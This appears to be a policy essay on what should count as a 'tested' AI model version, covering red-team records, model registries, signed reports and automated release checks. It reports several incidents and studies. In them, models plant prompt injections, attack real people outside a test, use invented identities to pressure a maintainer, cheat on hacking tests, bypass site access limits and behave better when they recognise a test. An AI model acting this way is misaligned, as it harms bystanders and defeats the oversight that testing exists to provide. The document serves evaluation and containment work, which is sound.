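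Executive Order 14409 may make some outside researchers more nervous. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally, and has no separate exception for research. The order is meant to catch criminals, and ordinary testing of a chatbot's answers is far from the crime it describes. Testing a product that can take actions comes closer. A researcher who plants hidden instructions in an email between two of her own Heron accounts risks little more than a suspension. If she sends the same email to a stranger and receives the contents of the stranger's inbox, she may have committed that crime, even if she only wanted to prove that it was possible.

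*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two promises that developers could make. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting faults. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise to protect researchers from losing their accounts, for instance by letting universities or other trusted bodies vouch for them, or by providing a fair appeal after a suspension.

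Developers can reasonably worry that a criminal would claim to be a researcher. A safe harbour can therefore require conduct that would hinder a criminal: using only test accounts, stopping as soon as private data appears, and reporting the fault promptly. It doesn't have to grant immunity for harm to others. A harder problem is that a developer's promise binds only the developer, not a prosecutor or a hospital whose records leaked during the test.

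A release rule can't depend on outside volunteers, because nobody can know whether any will turn up. But their reports can trigger a test. A developer's rule could require a named engineer at the company to try to reproduce each credible report within a few days and, if the attack works, to start a red-team test of the version in use.

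## Deciding what counts as tested

An outside researcher's report can start a new test of Heron, but someone also has to decide when that test is finished. Once a version meets the definition of "tested", the trigger no longer applies and the company can move on to release. If any test counts, a ten-minute automatic scan gives a version the same status as a month of attacks by a skilled team.

Current practice has no ready-made definition of "tested". Majumdar and colleagues report that the field has no consensus on the scope or structure of red-teaming, or on how to assess it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on security red-teaming. Security teams often begin by agreeing rules of engagement with the client, such as what they may attack and how, but none of the AI papers reported a preparatory stage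 like this. Without one, it is hard to tell afterwards whether the testers finished what they set out to do.

"Tested" also has to mean something different from "safe". A team that finds twenty serious faults in a version has still tested it. If only a good result counted, a company would have a reason to repeat the test until the version passed and discard the earlier results. The status should therefore show that a defined test took place and what the findings were. Someone should decide separately whether those findings allow a release.

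### The minimum evidence

A test record first has to identify the exact model version and state which safeguards were on during the test. Testers often switch off a model's filters to find out what the model can do, and leave them on to find out what a user can get from it. Both kinds of test are useful, but a test with the filters off can't show whether the filters work.

The record then needs to list the risks that the testers covered and those they left out, because results don't transfer easily between tasks. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives the example of a model that correctly answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity test. The model will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set, but its score may not predict how well it would do in a real attack. A company that wants to claim that Heron won't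 help with hacking therefore needs to have tested it on hacking tasks.

Testers' skills matter for the same reason. Majumdar and colleagues note that most testing is in English, and that most employees who do red-teaming have limited knowledge of areas such as law, history and other cultures. A record can list the testers' relevant experience and languages without publishing their names. It should also show who chose them, who paid them and whether they work on the product, so readers can judge their independence.

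Even independent testers usually get limited access to the model, limited technical information and limited time. With more access, they miss fewer dangerous abilities and raise fewer false alarms. The record should list what they could use, such as the chat window, the logs, the model's written reasoning or the weights.

Effort is harder to define. A minimum number of hours is easy to check, but testers can fill the hours with variations on one weak attack. A minimum number of prompts is worse, because a program can send thousands in minutes. A better rule combines a minimum number of hours with a stopping condition, such as ten hours of testing without finding a new kind of fault. The record should still give the hours and the number of attempts, separated into human and automatic work.

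The results should show how many attempts the testers made at each kind of harm and how many succeeded. A single overall score can hide one terrible fault among hundreds of harmless answers. Testers must also be able to record a result as "inconclusive", since they sometimes can't tell what it means.

Some findings will stay unresolved because, as Sinha and colleagues point out, many well-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix. Researchers have studied one of them, altered images that fool image-recognition models, for over a decade with little progress. It is more realistic to require a named person in charge of each open finding, and a measure that limits the damage in the meantime, than to require a company to fix every fault before release. The stricter rule would block nearly every release or, more likely, encourage testers to record fewer faults. After a fix, testers need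 to repeat the attack and check that the repair hasn't caused a new problem, as Majumdar and colleagues recommend.

Finally, the status should expire after a set time, or sooner if any of a listed set of changes occurs. A credible report of a new kind of attack should also end it early, because a powerful new attack can make earlier results out of date. In February 2026, for example, UK AISI introduced an automatic technique for producing jailbreaks that work against the best-defended systems. A red team that finished in January could not have used it. If a supplier reuses an earlier model's results, as EU rules sometimes allow, the time limit should run from the earlier test.

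### Two records for the same product

Suppose the company has fixed the fault that let a stranger steal a Heron user's email and now wants to release the repaired version. The table shows two records it might produce.

| | Adequate record | Inadequate record | What the difference hides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version | Heron 2.1, build 12, with the email tool and all filters on, and the system prompt of 9 May | Heron 2 | Whether anyone tested the repaired build |
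| Risks | Email theft, unrequested emails and leaks of the system prompt. Weapons advice not covered | General safety | Whether anyone tried to steal email |
| Testers | Two security specialists from an outside firm on a fixed fee, and one employee from another team | Product team | The testers' skills and their stake in the launch |
| Access | Chat window, test inboxes, system prompt and logs | Chat window, email tool off | Every attack that arrives by email |
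| Effort | 44 hours of work by people, with 600 attempts by hand and 5,200 by a program | One automatic scan of 300 prompts, 12 minutes | Attacks that take several steps or some thought |
| Results | Email theft: 0 of 2,900 attempts. Unrequested emails: 9 of 1,500. Prompt leaks: 28 of 1,400 | Passed, 98% | What happened in the six failures |
| Open findings | Unrequested emails in very long conversations. The head of the email team is in charge, and Heron must ask before sending until a fix is ready | None | Who will deal with the six failures |
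| Expiry | 21 November, or earlier if the weights, tools or safeguards change or a new attack appears | None | Whether the result still applies next year |

Every entry in the inadequate record could be true. The product team ran a scan, and 294 of the 300 answers were acceptable. But the scan could not have found the email fault because the tool was off.

With the adequate record, the product director can decide whether to release Heron knowing what the testers found, and anyone who reviews the decision later can see the same facts. The director still has to judge how much the findings matter, because nine unrequested emails might be a small nuisance for a family but a disaster for a law firm.

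### What the published standards cover

Published guidance, all of it voluntary, covers much of this evidence. NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024) suggests actions, including red-teaming, for managing a long list of risks. NIST's later draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (2026), covers how to choose, run and report benchmark tests. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are developing a series on AI testing, numbered 42119. Japan's AI Safety Institute has a *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety*, and OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a *GenAI Red Teaming Guide*.

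| Guidance | Status | When to test | How to test | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST's profile | Final, July 2024 | Before deployment and regularly afterwards | Suggested actions for each risk | None |
| NIST's benchmark practices | Draft, January 2026 | Not its subject | Detailed advice on automatic tests | None |
| ISO/IEC 42119 | Part 2, an overview of AI testing, came out in 2025. Part 7, on red-teaming, was still in development that year | Left to the organisation's test plan | Applies general software-testing methods to AI | None |
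| Japan's guide | Version 1.10, March 2025 | Before release in principle, and again in use as needed | Steps from planning to repair, with a role for each participant | None |
| OWASP's guide | Version 1.0, January 2025 | Mostly left to the organisation | Attacks on the model, its safeguards, the surrounding software and the product in use | None |

Japan's guide is the most useful on when to test and who should take part. It ties the main test to release, which is a definite event, and includes experts from the field where the product will be used as well as the people who plan and carry out the attacks. But it calls for testing after release "as needed", which leaves the same gap as "where appropriate" in a company's own rule. OWASP's guide is stronger on what to attack because it covers the software around the model, where Heron's email fault would show up.

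The last column is empty because general guidance can't set one pass mark for every system. A 2% chance of leaking a secret may be tolerable for a museum's discount code but not for a hospital's records. A company writing a release rule knows what its system protects, so it has to set the pass mark itself. It should do this before testing begins, because it is tempting to decide afterwards that the result was good enough. For Heron, the company might decide that a single successful email theft blocks the release, while a prompt leak only needs a repair date.

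More detailed guidance is coming. In July 2026 a network of public AI institutes from nine countries and the EU completed its first best-practice document on evaluation, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In October UK AISI announced that it would help developers establish best practice that could later inform formal standards. It is not trying to impose requirements, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), so this work won't by itself oblige anyone to test.

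### Models that recognise a test

Even a complete record with no failures can mislead if the model behaved well only because it recognised the test. The best recent evidence comes from a UK AISI cybersecurity exercise in July 2026, during which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project run by people unconnected with the exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then checked whether other models would do the same. They built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model had a hacking challenge with a clearly stated target, and measured how often it tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge. They also read each model's written reasoning to see why it stopped when it did.

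| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
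| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 would look equally safe in a record that gave only their scores. But GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked too difficult, so it might go further if an attack were easier.

The zero for Opus 5.5 has a different weakness. Anthropic's newer models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to raise the possibility that they were in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 identified it as an alignment test 45% of the time, and the newer models did so more often. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

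Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly described its tools' replies as fabricated in its reasoning. A model that believes nothing is real may attack more freely than it would in real use, so the 32% is hard to interpret. The researchers left Astra out of another part of their study for this reason. Still, they advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model describes its surroundings as simulated. Mythos 5 had also described the real people it attacked in July as simulated.

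In that other part of the study, the researchers recreated the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code in July. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work to add up to 16 signs that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four of these signs, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack was out of bounds and would harm someone. But when it continued the task instead of answering questions, it attacked in every run, even with all 16. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

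A red team that tested Mythos 5 only by asking it questions would have been falsely reassured. A product that can take actions should therefore count as tested only if the testing included long tasks as well as conversations. The record should also report how often the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested. That figure is only a rough guide, because it depends on the model's written reasoning, which may be incomplete or wrong.

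### How much testing, and by whom

Small tests miss rare behaviour. Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs in the July exercise, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If UK AISI had done only one of those runs, chosen at random, it would have had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and with five runs about a 29% chance. The most serious attack came mainly from a single run, so even a fairly large test could easily have missed it.

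Attacks by people show a similar pattern. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition to attack 22 AI agents, models that can take actions with tools. More than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or roughly one in 30. If each attempt had that chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have about a 50% chance of failing every time. Real attempts vary a lot in quality, but an afternoon of failed casual prompts is clearly weak evidence that a model is secure.

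Short tests can also end before the behaviour that testers are looking for appears. Opus 4.8 often ran out of working memory in the 100 scenarios, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that its 8% might have been higher in longer runs. Anthropic had a similar problem with its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use inside the company. The institute concludes that control should rely more on staged release and live monitoring than on tests before deployment. That is sensible for behaviour that takes weeks to emerge, but it does not justify skipping a test for faults that a team could find in two days.

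Programs can make many more attempts than people, but they find different things. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 hacking challenges involving language models. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Programs did best where an attacker had to search through many possibilities. On some challenges that needed creative reasoning, people who succeeded were about five times faster than programs. Only 5.2% of users automated their attacks, and they may have been more skilled to begin with, so the comparison probably overstates the programs' advantage.

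Another 2025 study, *The Attacker Moves Second*, suggests that human testers are still needed. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of whose developers had reported that almost no attacks got through. Automated attacks adapted to each defence beat most of them more than 90% of the time. The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 human participants, who defeated every defence they faced. The developers had tested their defences, but with weaker attacks than a determined opponent would use.

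A definition of "tested" should require both automatic tests and attacks by human experts. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* describes a practical order, in which automatic tests come first and human experts use the results to choose which areas to attack. People also need to read what the model did, because a model that cheats gets the same score as one that has the skill. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability.

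### Why the test needs containment

Testers can make a test harder for a model to recognise by making it more realistic, for example by connecting the model to the internet, but a more realistic test can also cause damage outside the test. UK AISI's July exercise compared two simulated computer networks, which seven models tried to break into over 122 runs. The institute gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off filters meant to prevent misuse.

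Models took 19 actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented several identities to pressure the maintainer who was reviewing its malicious code. UK AISI found no resulting harm, because the maintainer was alert and refused the code.

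UK AISI had opened the connection itself, so the models didn't break out of anything. It had relied on a risk judgment made for weaker models and hadn't revisited it soon enough. Some of the tasks also contained mistakes that made them look impossible to solve as intended, which may have pushed the models to try other routes. The activity began on 25 July, and staff noticed it on 28 July only because a general security alarm picked up unusual traffic. They stopped every run within an hour. If someone had been monitoring the exercise itself, the activity might have ended days earlier.

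Developers have had similar problems. On 9 October Anthropic reported several kinds of unintended action by its Claude models during tests and internal use. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and got around limits on data access. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the effects as minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

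A developer may not know which of its tests can reach the internet. Earlier in the year Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them, from January.

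Containment usually starts with a sandbox, an isolated environment where the model can run programs without reaching anything outside. The Mythos 5 runs with an explicit order not to attack showed that instructions alone are not enough. In *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, Australia's cybersecurity agency also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The agency recommends giving the model few permissions, using passwords that expire quickly and practising an emergency shutdown. Anthropic has added a program that checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access during a test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the program blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

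These measures make a test less realistic, and the model may more easily recognise that it is being tested. Testers can recover some realism with copies of websites, invented inboxes and a short list of outside addresses that the model may contact. UK AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. A test record should state what internet access the model had and why, because a result from a sealed sandbox may not hold for a product that can access the whole web.

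Containment can also delay a test. UK AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the incident and could not resume most of its testing until around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A developer waiting for a result during those two months would have been tempted to count the unfinished test. The definition should rule that out by treating a version as untested until the testers have finished their work and written up their findings.

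## Recording which models have been tested

Staff at a company with forty model versions in use can't remember which ones the red team attacked, and nobody outside the company can check what they remember. Both problems require a model registry, which is a record of model versions and facts about them, but each requires a different kind.

Engineers use a company's internal registry to track which weights are running where, which version came from which, and which one to restore if an update goes wrong. For example, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, it had to know which version to put back. An internal registry can include trade secrets because only staff read it. A public or government registry lets outsiders see which models exist and who is responsible for them. It holds much less information and depends on developers to submit it. If both kinds use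 the same identifier for each version, a regulator who doubts a public entry can ask for the matching internal one.

### What a record contains

A record that is meant to show whether someone has tested a model needs seven entries:

1. An identifier that nobody reuses, such as "Heron 2.1, build 12"
2. A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights
3. The parent model, if the version is a modified copy
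4. The responsible organisation, with a person to contact
5. The tested status
6. The evidence for that status, usually a test report
7. The date on which the status expires

A program computes the fingerprint by running the whole file of weights through a hash function, which turns data of any size into a short string, 64 characters long for the common SHA-256 function. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same fingerprint, so two people who get the same fingerprint can be confident that they have the same weights.

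The fingerprint doesn't measure how different two models are. A compressed copy of Heron and a model built from scratch would look equally unrelated to the original. The record therefore lists the parent separately, and it has to rely on whoever made the copy to name the parent honestly.

The fingerprint also doesn't cover anything outside the weights. A registry that identified models by their weights alone would treat Heron 2.1 as the same model as 2.0, even though 2.1 added an email tool, and would show it as tested in March. The company can prevent this by taking a second fingerprint, of a file that lists the version's tools, filters, settings and system prompt. Regulators already track other products this closely. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a design for national registries, cites the US database of medical devices, which gives each device a unique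 identifier and records its model and version.

### Six statuses and how a version moves between them

| Status | Meaning | What puts a version there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unregistered | The registry has no record of the version | Someone creates the version and doesn't enter it |
| Untested | A record exists, but nobody has completed a test | The developer registers the version, or testers abandon a test |
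| In test | Testers are at work and haven't reported | The testers confirm that they have a plan and working access |
| Tested with findings | A completed test left at least one fault open | The testers file a report that lists open faults |
| Tested | A completed test left no known fault open | The testers file a report with no open faults |
| Expired | The result is too old to rely on | The expiry date passes, or a credible new attack appears |

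The company finishes Heron 2.1 build 12 on 9 May and registers it, so its status starts as "untested". On 14 May the testers confirm that they have access, and the status changes to "in test". On 21 May they report that Heron still sends unrequested emails in very long conversations, so the status changes to "tested with findings", which expires on 21 November.

In July the company fine-tunes a copy of build 12 on legal letters to make Heron Legal, a version for law firms. The copy has a new fingerprint and gets its own record, which names build 12 as the parent and starts as untested. Build 12's status doesn't carry over because fine-tuning can weaken refusals. The testers repeat the attacks from May and add some about confidentiality. They find that Heron Legal will quote one client's letters in a reply to another. The company retrains the copy to fix this, which changes the weights again,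 so the repaired copy is also a new version and needs its own test. It passes, and its status changes to tested on 30 July.

A repair usually creates a new version, so a version's status rarely changes from "tested with findings" to "tested". The old record stays as it was. This makes the registry longer, but keeps it accurate for customers who never install the repair.

In October a researcher publishes a new way to hide instructions in an email, and it works on build 12. The company marks build 12 as expired a month early. It then searches for every version that has build 12 as a parent, finds Heron Legal and marks that as expired too. Without the parent entry, law firms might have relied on an outdated test until January.

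### Signed test records

So far, a product manager could still type "tested" into the record of an untested version. A digital signature can prevent this. The testers keep a secret number, called a private key, and publish a matching public key. When they finish, a program uses the private key and the report to compute a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this report. If someone changes one word of the report, or one character of a fingerprint in it, the check fails.

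The registry can be set to show a version as tested only if it receives a report with a valid signature from an approved tester and both fingerprints in the report match the record. The product manager can't write such a report alone. The manager also can't attach the March report on Heron 2.0 to version 2.1, because the two versions have different tools and the second fingerprint won't match. If the testers include the expiry date in what they sign, the company can't quietly extend it.

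A signature proves whose key was used to sign a report and that nobody has altered the report since. It doesn't prove that the report is true or that the work was any good, because a tester can sign a false report, and can sign off on a twelve-minute scan as easily as on 44 hours of attacks.

It is also hard to prove that the testers attacked the model whose fingerprint appears in their report. Testers who work through a chat window never see the weights, so they have to copy the fingerprint from the developer, which could have given them access to a more cautious version of the model. The registry can require the developer to sign a statement that it supplied the listed version throughout the test. The developer could still lie, but there would be evidence that it made the false statement. Some recent chips can produce signed evidence of which software they are running, which would make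 lying harder. Customers have the same problem after release, since they can't see which version is answering them.

A company could hire three teams, submit only the mildest report and withhold the other two, and the signature on the submitted report would still be valid. The in-test status can help reveal this if the company has to enter each test before anyone knows the result, because the record will then show any test that started but never produced a report.

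### The model that nobody registered

All of this depends on each version having a record. An unregistered model can't be marked as untested, so a regulator who asks for a list of every untested version will see only those that developers were honest enough to register. The registry also can't show whether a company with no entries has built no models or has failed to register them.

A partial remedy is to treat a model with no record as untested, so that anyone who looks it up and finds nothing refuses to use it. This works only when someone looks the model up. Other groups may come across it in their own work, and each sees a different part of it.

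Compute providers see large training runs. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, proposed tracking the data centres that can train frontier models efficiently and having their operators check the identity of customers who use a lot of computing power. A regulator could compare those customers with the companies in the registry. The comparison would miss most distilled models and fine-tuned copies, which take little compute, and a developer that owns its data centre would be reporting on itself.

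Websites that host model weights can compute a fingerprint for every uploaded file. Fingerprints are bad at blocking known dangerous files, because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. They work much better when the host accepts only files that match a record of a tested model, because it would then reject a file that had been changed. Hosts carry millions of models, most of them small and harmless, so this rule would have to apply only above some level of size or ability.

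Customers can ask the seller for proof of registration, but a model used only inside a company has no customers. If the company also owns its computers, there is no outside host to check either, and a whistleblower may be the only way to learn that the model is unregistered. An engineer is unlikely to risk their job to report a missing registration unless the law protects the report and someone has the power to act on it.

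Developers have reasonable objections to registering. McKernon and colleagues accept that details such as a model's design and training data are commercially valuable, and that leaking them could help careless developers or speed up a race between companies. Most of those details are irrelevant to whether someone tested a version. The public part of a record can be limited to the identifier, the organisation, the status and the expiry date, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from a fingerprint. But rivals who see a new version marked as untested can infer that a launch may be near, so the registry could show such entries only to the regulator until release. The registry would still attract hackers, which is a good reason to leave full test reports with the developer and store only their fingerprints centrally.

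To keep costs down, McKernon and colleagues would group models into families, let developers maintain full information only on the most capable members, and ask them to confirm or correct it twice a year. This suits a government that wants to follow the frontier, but it would leave gaps in a test record. Heron Legal is no more capable than its parent, so the family's entry would omit its confidentiality fault. A better way to save work is to have software fill in the identifier, fingerprints and parent whenever an engineer creates a version, which would cost very little compared with a test.

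Registration is hardest for developers who publish their weights, because they can register what they release but not the copies that strangers make from it. Requiring them to register every copy would amount to a ban on publishing. The duty could instead fall on whoever offers a copy to others, but a student who shares a fine-tuned model with classmates can't hire a red team. For small projects, it seems fairer to allow the copy and label it as untested, so that users know. One advantage of open weights is that anyone who downloads them can compute the fingerprint and confirm that this is the version in the test report, which customers of a closed model can't do.

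### Which registries require a test

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) was an early proposal for a government registry. EU and Chinese law provide for registries, and the FRONTIER Act would create one in the US. Only China requires a model to be tested as part of registration.

| Registry | Legal position | What it lists | Who can read it | Does entry require a test? |
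| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 proposal | Never adopted | Models slightly more capable than GPT-4, and above | Government only | No |
| EU database | Law, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 | High-risk AI systems | Mostly public | Not as part of the entry, though other rules require testing before sale |
| China's filing system | Law, in operation | Generative AI services for the public | Government, with a short public list | Yes, a safety assessment. Apps built on a filed model have a lighter procedure |
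| FRONTIER Act | Bill, July text | Large developers, not models | Government, with a public list of companies | No |

Under the 2023 proposal by Hadfield and colleagues, developers would tell the government in confidence about a model's size, training methods, training data and known abilities. They deliberately left out a testing requirement because they wanted governments to find out what existed before deciding how to regulate it. Their most useful idea was to outlaw using an unregistered model as well as offering one, which gives every customer a reason to ask for proof of registration. McKernon and colleagues, who include Hadfield, later added fines based on a developer's turnover and a duty to report the results of "any" evaluations. Like the 2023 executive order, that duty leaves developers that run no evaluations with nothing to report.

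McKernon and colleagues see the EU database as close to a contact directory. A supplier of a high-risk system must declare that it meets the AI Act's requirements, including those on testing, but for most stand-alone systems the supplier makes that assessment itself. The Commission had proposed dropping registration for suppliers who decide that their system is exempt from the high-risk rules. Negotiators restored the requirement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*, and Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) dates the final adoption to 29 June. The restored entries may be the most valuable in the database, because there is now a record when a supplier wrongly exempts itself. General-purpose models such as GPT-6 are not in this database. The Act requires the Commission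 to publish a separate list of those with systemic risk, based on compute notices and its own decisions.

China's system does much more. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) describes it as pre-market approval. To file a large model, a company submits a security self-assessment, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Local officials then hold several rounds of consultation and testing.

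The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025, gives the details, and Pi and colleagues report that it serves in practice as the standard for filing. It calls for companies to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly, covering 31 risks that range from inciting subversion of the state to discrimination and breaches of privacy. To pass, a model must give answers free of all 31 risks in at least 90% of the sample. This test is closer to a benchmark than to red-teaming. The list of risks does not specifically mention help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

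Under the standard, an important update should trigger a new safety assessment, but the company decides which updates are important and does the assessment itself. Separately, companies have ten working days to report changes to the information they filed.

By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 apps or functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), its notice on services filed in September and October. MLex reported totals of 748 and 435 for the end of 2025 in *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Registered apps, which use a model that someone has already filed, are growing faster than filed services. Pi and colleagues explain that registration is mainly for record-keeping and involves no substantive approval. If an app gave a filed model access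 to email, the riskiest part of the product would probably go through registration, the lighter procedure.

The Chinese system is good at getting people to check whether a model has been filed. Apps already in use must display the model's name and its filing or registration number, and some app stores ask for a number before they list a new app. The system is less good at recording versions. DeepSeek had only two entries in the related register of algorithms by November 2025, the first of them from seven months before the model that made it famous, so that register doesn't follow each new version. Pi and colleagues also doubt that officials can fully verify such detailed submissions. And *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) points out that China's generative AI rules apply to public services, not to internal research and use, so a company can run an unreleased model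 without filing it.

The version of the FRONTIER Act that the House of Representatives referred to committee on 23 July would require some AI developers to register. The requirement covers developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Such a company could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a statement of its names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Once it had filed, it could release any number of untested models without breaking the registration rule.

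Another part of the same bill would come closer to a registry of models. The House of Representatives text also requires a public report on each new or substantially modified frontier model, with its release date, any assessments of catastrophic risk under the developer's framework, and the results. Developers would have to publish the summaries in a machine-readable format, so anyone could collect them into a list of models. The list would still need fingerprints to show which version a result applied to, and expiry dates to show whether the result was current.

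### Evidence from clinical trials

Medicine has required researchers to register trials in advance for long enough that the effects can be measured. Drug companies and universities could once run several trials of a treatment and publish only those that came out well, much as an AI developer could withhold bad test reports. In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish trials begun after 1 July 2005 only if researchers had registered them before enrolling the first patient.

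Trial registrations rose quickly in response. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted 13,153 trials on the main US register in May and 22,714 in October, an increase of 73%. The UK's register of algorithms in government, which Pi and colleagues compare with China's, also grew after it became compulsory for central government in February 2024. It had fewer than ten records in 2022 and about eighty by 2025, even though departments face no penalty for leaving a tool out.

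Researchers may also have begun to report results more honestly. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large US trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when the register opened, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later. Registration made it harder for researchers to choose the most flattering measure after seeing the data, but it may not explain the whole drop, because other things also changed over those years, including the standard treatments that new drugs had to beat.

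Getting researchers to report on time was much harder. A 2007 US law requires them to post the results of many trials within a year of completion. In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Only 41% had reported within the year, and 36% had not reported at all. The law allowed fines of about $10,000 a day, but the government had not collected any.

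The journals could refuse publication, which researchers badly wanted, and they checked for a registration when researchers asked to publish. Chinese app stores are in a similar position. A fine for a missing report, by contrast, works only if an official notices the gap and decides to pursue it. A company that has spent $1 billion on AI could also easily afford the FRONTIER Act's penalty for operating without a registration statement, which is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year.

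## Automating the start of a test

Medical journals got researchers to register their trials by refusing to publish papers on unregistered ones. A company can build a similar requirement into the software that publishes its models. When an engineer asks to release a version, the software checks whether that version has been tested. If it hasn't, the software blocks the release and starts the missing test.

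Pillar Security's *Untested Model*, an entry in its security framework, SAIL, states this idea most directly. It lists as a risk any model or major version whose adversarial testing is "insufficient or undocumented". It recommends requiring documented red-team evidence before approval and automating checks for test coverage in CI/CD, the programs that build, test and publish each new version of a product. In SAIL 2.0 the entry became *Untested Agent*, which also covers tools, chains of reasoning and tasks that one agent hands to another. Heron 2.1 would have fallen under the newer entry as soon as it gained its email tool. Both entries are only a few lines long, so a company still has to work out how the check should operate.

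### Noticing, running and deciding

A company could automate three jobs: noticing that a test is due, running the test, and deciding whether to release the model.

Noticing that a test is due is the easiest step to automate because the software only has to compare records, not judge the model. Its mistakes also do little harm if the rule leans towards testing, since the worst result is an unnecessary test. People do this job badly because nothing reminds them of a test that nobody booked.

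Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment* describes a tool that a pipeline can start automatically. The tool generates eight kinds of harmful requests, sends them to the model, and retries the ones the model refuses with other attacks. These include translating the request into Chinese and having another model rewrite it after each refusal. Red Hat offers the tool as a preview and does not recommend it for production use.

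OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a different kind of automatic test, which uses real conversations. The company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, replaces the old model's last reply with one from the new model, and uses software to search the new replies for bad behaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations, and its estimates of how often a fault would occur after release were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The models had trouble recognising the test. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost 100% of conventional tests.

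But this method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a determined attacker may need only one success. Old conversations also become a poor guide when a product gains a new tool. They would have been little help with Heron 2.1, because nobody had yet used Heron with email. OpenAI says the method complements red-teaming but doesn't replace it. Its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes using fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits together, and explains where each falls short.

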